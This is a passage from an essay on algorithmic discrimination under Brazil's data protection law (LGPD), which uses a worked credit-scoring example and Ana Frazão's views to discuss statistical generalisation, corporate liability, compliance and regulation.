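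Once he has the list of trips, the driver can send in the bill for repairing his phone. If the company withholds the list, citing secrecy, the ANPD could order an audit, but auditors looking for discrimination could easily miss a faulty phone. He would probably do better in court, where a judge could order the company to produce the trip records, under seal if necessary.

If the model is unintelligible, the company may be unable to explain how the 14 trips produced a score of 93, but it could still run the program without those trips. This driver's score would then fall below 90, so the dispute would be about whether the trips were evidence of fraud, which people can argue about without understanding the model. If another driver's score stayed above 90 without the suspicious trips, the company would have to find some other reason for removing him or admit that it cannot justify the decision.

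## Discrimination and the accountability of companies

The LGPD forbids companies from processing personal data for "unlawful or abusive" discriminatory purposes, and the ANPD can audit secret systems to look for such discrimination. But a company can also discriminate unintentionally, for example through statistical discrimination, which Frazão criticised in her interview with Revista CNJ. She also said that the more common a prejudice is in society, the more an algorithm will tend to repeat it.

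### A reliable applicant from a riskier group

Suppose a lender has records on 20,000 past borrowers, half from the north of a city and half from the south. Its software estimates an applicant's risk of default from their district alone, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 5%.

| Past borrowers | Number | Defaulted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| South | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |

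A nurse from the south applies. She has worked at the same hospital for eleven years and has never missed a payment. The software estimates her risk at 8% and rejects her application.

The software has made no statistical mistake. If the lender accepted another 10,000 people from the south, about 800 would probably default, as predicted. But by refusing all 10,000, the lender also turns away about 9,200 who would have repaid. *Discriminação Algorítmica* (Mendes and Mattiuzzo, 2019) explains such generalisations with an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. We can fairly say that bulldogs have bad hips if they have them more often than other dogs, even though most bulldogs' hips are fine.

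The nurse would also be worse off if the lender charged her more instead of refusing her. If a default costs the lender the whole loan, it must charge about 4.2% interest in the north and 8.7% in the south to break even, leaving aside its other costs. On a one-year loan of 10,000 reais, she would pay about 450 reais extra because of other people's defaults.

Bad data cause a different kind of harm. Suppose 400 of the 800 southern borrowers had paid, but a collection agency had failed to record it. The true rate in the south would then be 4%, and correcting the records would remove the difference between the districts. Such errors are common. Mendes and Mattiuzzo cite a US Federal Trade Commission report that put the error rate in American credit reports at between 10% and 21%, depending on the type of error. Data can also leave people out. Costa's *A responsabilidade civil pelos danos causados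 pela inteligência artificial* describes how a face-analysis program failed to detect Joy Buolamwini, a Black researcher at MIT, because its makers had not trained it on a wide enough range of skin tones.

The nurse has no false record to correct, so she needs the lender to consider more facts about her. Suppose it adds job history and finds that only 3% of southerners with more than three years in the same job default. She would then get her loan. But if half the southern borrowers have been in their jobs that long, the default rate among the other half is 13%, and the lender would still refuse 4,350 people in that half who would have repaid. More data therefore reduces the problem but doesn't end it, and applicants give up some privacy in exchange.

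The law often judges people by their group. Mendes and Mattiuzzo point out that some fifteen-year-olds would vote responsibly and some drivers are safe above the speed limit, yet hardly anyone thinks a minimum voting age or a speed limit is unjust. So Frazão needs a reason why the nurse's case is worse. A second interview with her, *Entrevista a la profesora Ana Frazão, sobre parámetros éticos y legales* (published in a Brasília law journal under her full surname, as Vieira de Melo, 2026), suggests one. She says that automated judgments affect access to education, work, credit and health plans, and that they are often too obscure for people to knowingly oppose. A fifteen-year-old knows the voting rule and will soon be old enough, whereas the nurse may never learn that her address counted against her and can't easily change it.

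This is a good reason to require lenders to explain their decisions, but a weaker reason to forbid them from using districts, since a lender could publish the rule and keep applying it.

### Four types of discrimination

Mendes and Mattiuzzo divide algorithmic discrimination into four types. The first, discrimination by statistical error, covers faulty data and faulty code, such as the unrecorded payments. The second, discrimination by generalisation, is what happens to the nurse and comes closest to what Frazão calls statistical discrimination. The third uses sensitive information, for example by basing credit scores on religion, which Brazil's 2011 law on credit histories forbids even if religion predicts default. The fourth penalises people for exercising a right. German credit bureaus lowered the scores of people who asked to see them, on the grounds that they defaulted more often, and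 Germany changed its law in response. Article 21 of the LGPD has a similar rule, so a Brazilian lender may not lower people's scores for requesting a review under Article 20.

*Discriminação algorítmica no Brasil* (Sainz, Gabardo and Ongaratto, 2024) notes that scholars have not agreed on how to classify algorithmic discrimination. The types can overlap. If most people in the southern districts are Black and most in the northern ones are white, a lender that sorts applicants by district is partly sorting them by race, even if it never asks about race.

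Sainz and colleagues observe that leaving out sensitive information can itself be discriminatory when a fair result depends on it. For example, recruitment software without data on maternity leave might treat a mother's year away from work as ordinary unemployment.

### How prejudice becomes a pattern

Frazão published two JOTA columns on algorithmic discrimination, on 16 and 23 June 2021. Costa cites the second for the view that dealing with discriminatory decisions starts with refuting the usual arguments that the systems making them are neutral.

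Mendes and Mattiuzzo give an example of why neutrality is hard to achieve. A programmer may believe that women make equally good mechanical engineers. But if most of the engineers in the company's data are men, the software may still treat being a man as relevant to the job.

The company may then hire fewer women, and its next set of data will contain even fewer female engineers. Mendes and Mattiuzzo call a characteristic "endogenous" when discrimination helps to produce the difference that seems to justify it. They contrast this with car insurance, where young men pay more because they have more accidents, but the higher premiums do not cause the accidents. The nurse's district could be either kind of characteristic. If southerners can borrow only from lenders that charge more, some will default because of the extra interest, and their defaults will seem to confirm the 8%.

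In the 2026 interview, Frazão said the legal difficulty is that artificial intelligence uses the past in order to repeat it, whereas the law also has to leave room for justice and change. For example, a company that hired few women for thirty years has no good reason to continue that pattern, however consistent it is.

Whether common prejudices become patterns, as Frazão claims, depends on what the software is trained to predict. If a company trains it to predict whom its managers would hire, it will copy their prejudices directly. Training it to predict who will do the job well is safer, though the managers' prejudices may still affect the performance reviews it learns from. Loan repayments are more objective than hiring decisions or performance reviews, but a lender has no repayment records for people it refused.

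### Biased people and biased software

People discriminate too. Mendes and Mattiuzzo cite a study led by Lincoln Quillian of Northwestern University, which found that white job applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants between 1990 and 2015. They also cite an argument by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein and colleagues that, with suitable regulation, algorithms could counteract human discrimination, because discrimination is easier to detect in software. An investigator can submit the same application to an algorithm twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results, but can't properly run this test on a manager, who will remember the first application.

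Frazão argues that automation reinforces bias even where it reduces noise. Reducing noise can itself hurt people who face prejudice. Suppose the nurse applies to five banks, and each loan officer independently has an even chance of refusing her. The chance that all five refuse is one in 32, or about 3%. If all five banks instead use the same scoring software, and it has an even chance of refusing her, the chance that they all refuse is 50%. The software is no more prejudiced than the loan officers, but applying to another bank no longer gives her a separate chance of approval.

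The case of Kyle Behm shows how this might happen in recruitment. Behm had nearly perfect scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, but struggled to find work after being diagnosed with bipolar disorder. He blamed a personality test made by Kronos and sued seven companies that used it.

A defender of Sunstein's view could reply that if many companies use the same software, correcting it once helps applicants at all of them, whereas changing the minds of hundreds of managers could take decades. But somebody has to test the software first, and trade secrecy often prevents outsiders from doing so, which leaves much of the work to the companies that make or use it.

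### Managers and their duty of care

Frazão said in the Vieira de Melo interview that companies are handing core management work to AI systems, in what is almost a new form of outsourcing. Some use these systems to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, and sometimes the system also carries out the decision. Companies also delegate investment policy and pricing.

Frazão argued in a 2019 chapter, as Costa reports, that managers can still be personally liable for choosing a system carelessly. The company should assess, as far as possible, whether the system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose and its risks. The supplier should explain the design, the data, the main features of the processing, how it assessed the risks, and how it will correct unwanted results.

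The lender's manager should therefore ask how many reliable applicants from each district the software refuses. It would refuse none in the north and all in the south. A careful manager would then look for a better model, or at least have employees check some of the southern applications.

Brazil's 1976 company law already requires managers to act with the care that an active and honest person would use in running their own business. Galvão (2023), in *Inteligência artificial, discriminação algorítmica e o dever de diligência dos administradores*, argues that this duty must be interpreted more specifically for AI, and that companies need compliance programmes and governance structures that can deal with algorithmic discrimination.

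Managers can meet a duty of care and still end up with a discriminatory system. Galvão accepts that this can happen even to companies that use the best technology available. If managers are liable only for carelessness, the victim then gets nothing from them. Santos, in *Governança algorítmica e a responsabilidade civil dos administradores perante as sociedades empresárias*, reports that, in the most common view, all the private parties that supply an AI system are jointly liable for the harm it causes, without any need to prove fault if the system is high-risk. Some authors would excuse a developer if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. Costa disagrees and would make those who develop or exploit AI bear that risk.

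These rules are compatible with Frazão's. The company could compensate the nurse and then recover the money from a manager who had chosen the software carelessly, a situation Santos examines. The company's liability matters more to the nurse, because she would find it very hard to prove what a manager knew.

### Compliance programmes, sanctions and courts

Frazão told Revista CNJ that compliance programmes are a way of organising a company to suit the risks it takes. The company should prevent the harm it can, detect the rest quickly, limit the damage and make changes so that it doesn't happen again. She argued that this is also good for business, since damage to a company's reputation can eventually threaten its survival.

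That argument works better for bad data than for statistical discrimination. A lender that wrongly records 400 defaults loses good customers, so it has its own reasons to correct the records. But refusing everyone from the south may be profitable if checking each applicant would cost more than the lender could earn from the reliable ones. The checks would then mainly benefit the nurse, and a voluntary programme is unlikely to make the lender pay for them.

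Frazão said that companies will not meet all their obligations merely because they are good corporate citizens, and that they need to know the state is ready to punish them. But the LGPD applies to practically everyone, and the state cannot supervise them all. She therefore favours regulated self-regulation, in which companies run their own programmes while the state clarifies the rules, offers incentives and can still impose sanctions. She also mentioned responsive regulation, a model in which the state punishes only when other strategies have failed.

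Courts are the last resort in this scheme, because Frazão expects effective regulation to prevent many disputes. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on the regulator acting, since the nurse will have to go to court if the ANPD never specifies when using a person's district becomes abusive.

### Whether the LGPD works

By the 2026 interview, Frazão sounded much less confident about enforcement. She said many unlawful practices continue despite the LGPD, and people who take them to the regulators or the higher courts do not get an adequate response. She gave no figures and named no practices.

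The evidence that most requests under Article 20 fail in court fits her complaint but doesn't prove it, since many of those requests came from drivers who wanted recognition as employees. A count of the ANPD's fines wouldn't settle the matter either, because a low number could mean that companies obey the law or that the authority rarely catches those that don't. A better test would be to follow a sample of well-founded complaints and record how many led the company to change its conduct.

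Frazão nevertheless rejected the idea that Brazil has no law on AI until Congress passes a new one. She said that the LGPD would already prevent many improper uses if companies complied with it, and that the Consumer Defence Code, Brazil's general consumer protection law, covers others. Costa is more pessimistic about the LGPD, saying that its protection against discrimination is still only a promise because its instruments are insufficient.

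Each seems right about different cases. Stricter enforcement would help a person whose lender ignores a request for information or refuses to correct a false debt, because the LGPD is clear about both. It would do less for the nurse, because the law forbids "unlawful or abusive" discrimination, and a lender could argue in good faith that using an accurate default rate is neither.

### Precaution and the cost of regulation

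Frazão also argued in 2026 that the state need not wait for conclusive evidence before it regulates AI. She relied on the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious risk while the science is still uncertain. She said regulators would make no progress if they waited for scientific consensus in such a fast-moving field. She added that the level of risk a society accepts is partly a social and cultural question, so the people affected should have a say.

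Evidence on discrimination in Brazil is limited. Sainz and colleagues searched for Brazilian legal research on the subject in 2023 and ended up with 36 works, which tended to discuss similar cases.

Frazão argued that regulation is the only way to reconcile the benefits of AI with fundamental rights. She was replying to the usual objection that regulation raises costs and discourages innovation, which the government made when it vetoed human review. She also cited *Power and Progress*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use a thousand years of history to dispute the idea that new technology always brings prosperity. In *A urgente necessidade de desaceleração dos avanços da IA*, a JOTA column of 17 September, Frazão (2026) calls it urgent to slow the advance of AI and refers to a recent, unexpected consensus on containing serious risks.

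The history shows that innovation can do harm, but not that a particular rule would do more good than harm. Delay can hurt the people precaution is meant to protect. If a regulator holds back a lender's new model for two years of study, and that model would rate the nurse as reliable, the lender will keep refusing her because of her district.

Frazão partly meets this objection by asking for rules that vary with the risk, including bans on the worst uses, such as autonomous weapons. For credit, precaution is a better argument for inexpensive duties than for bans. The ANPD could require lenders to record how many applicants they refuse in each district and to approve a small random sample of those they would normally reject. The repayments would show how many reliable people the software was turning away. Lenders would lose some money on the sample, but regulators would have evidence for their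 decisions.
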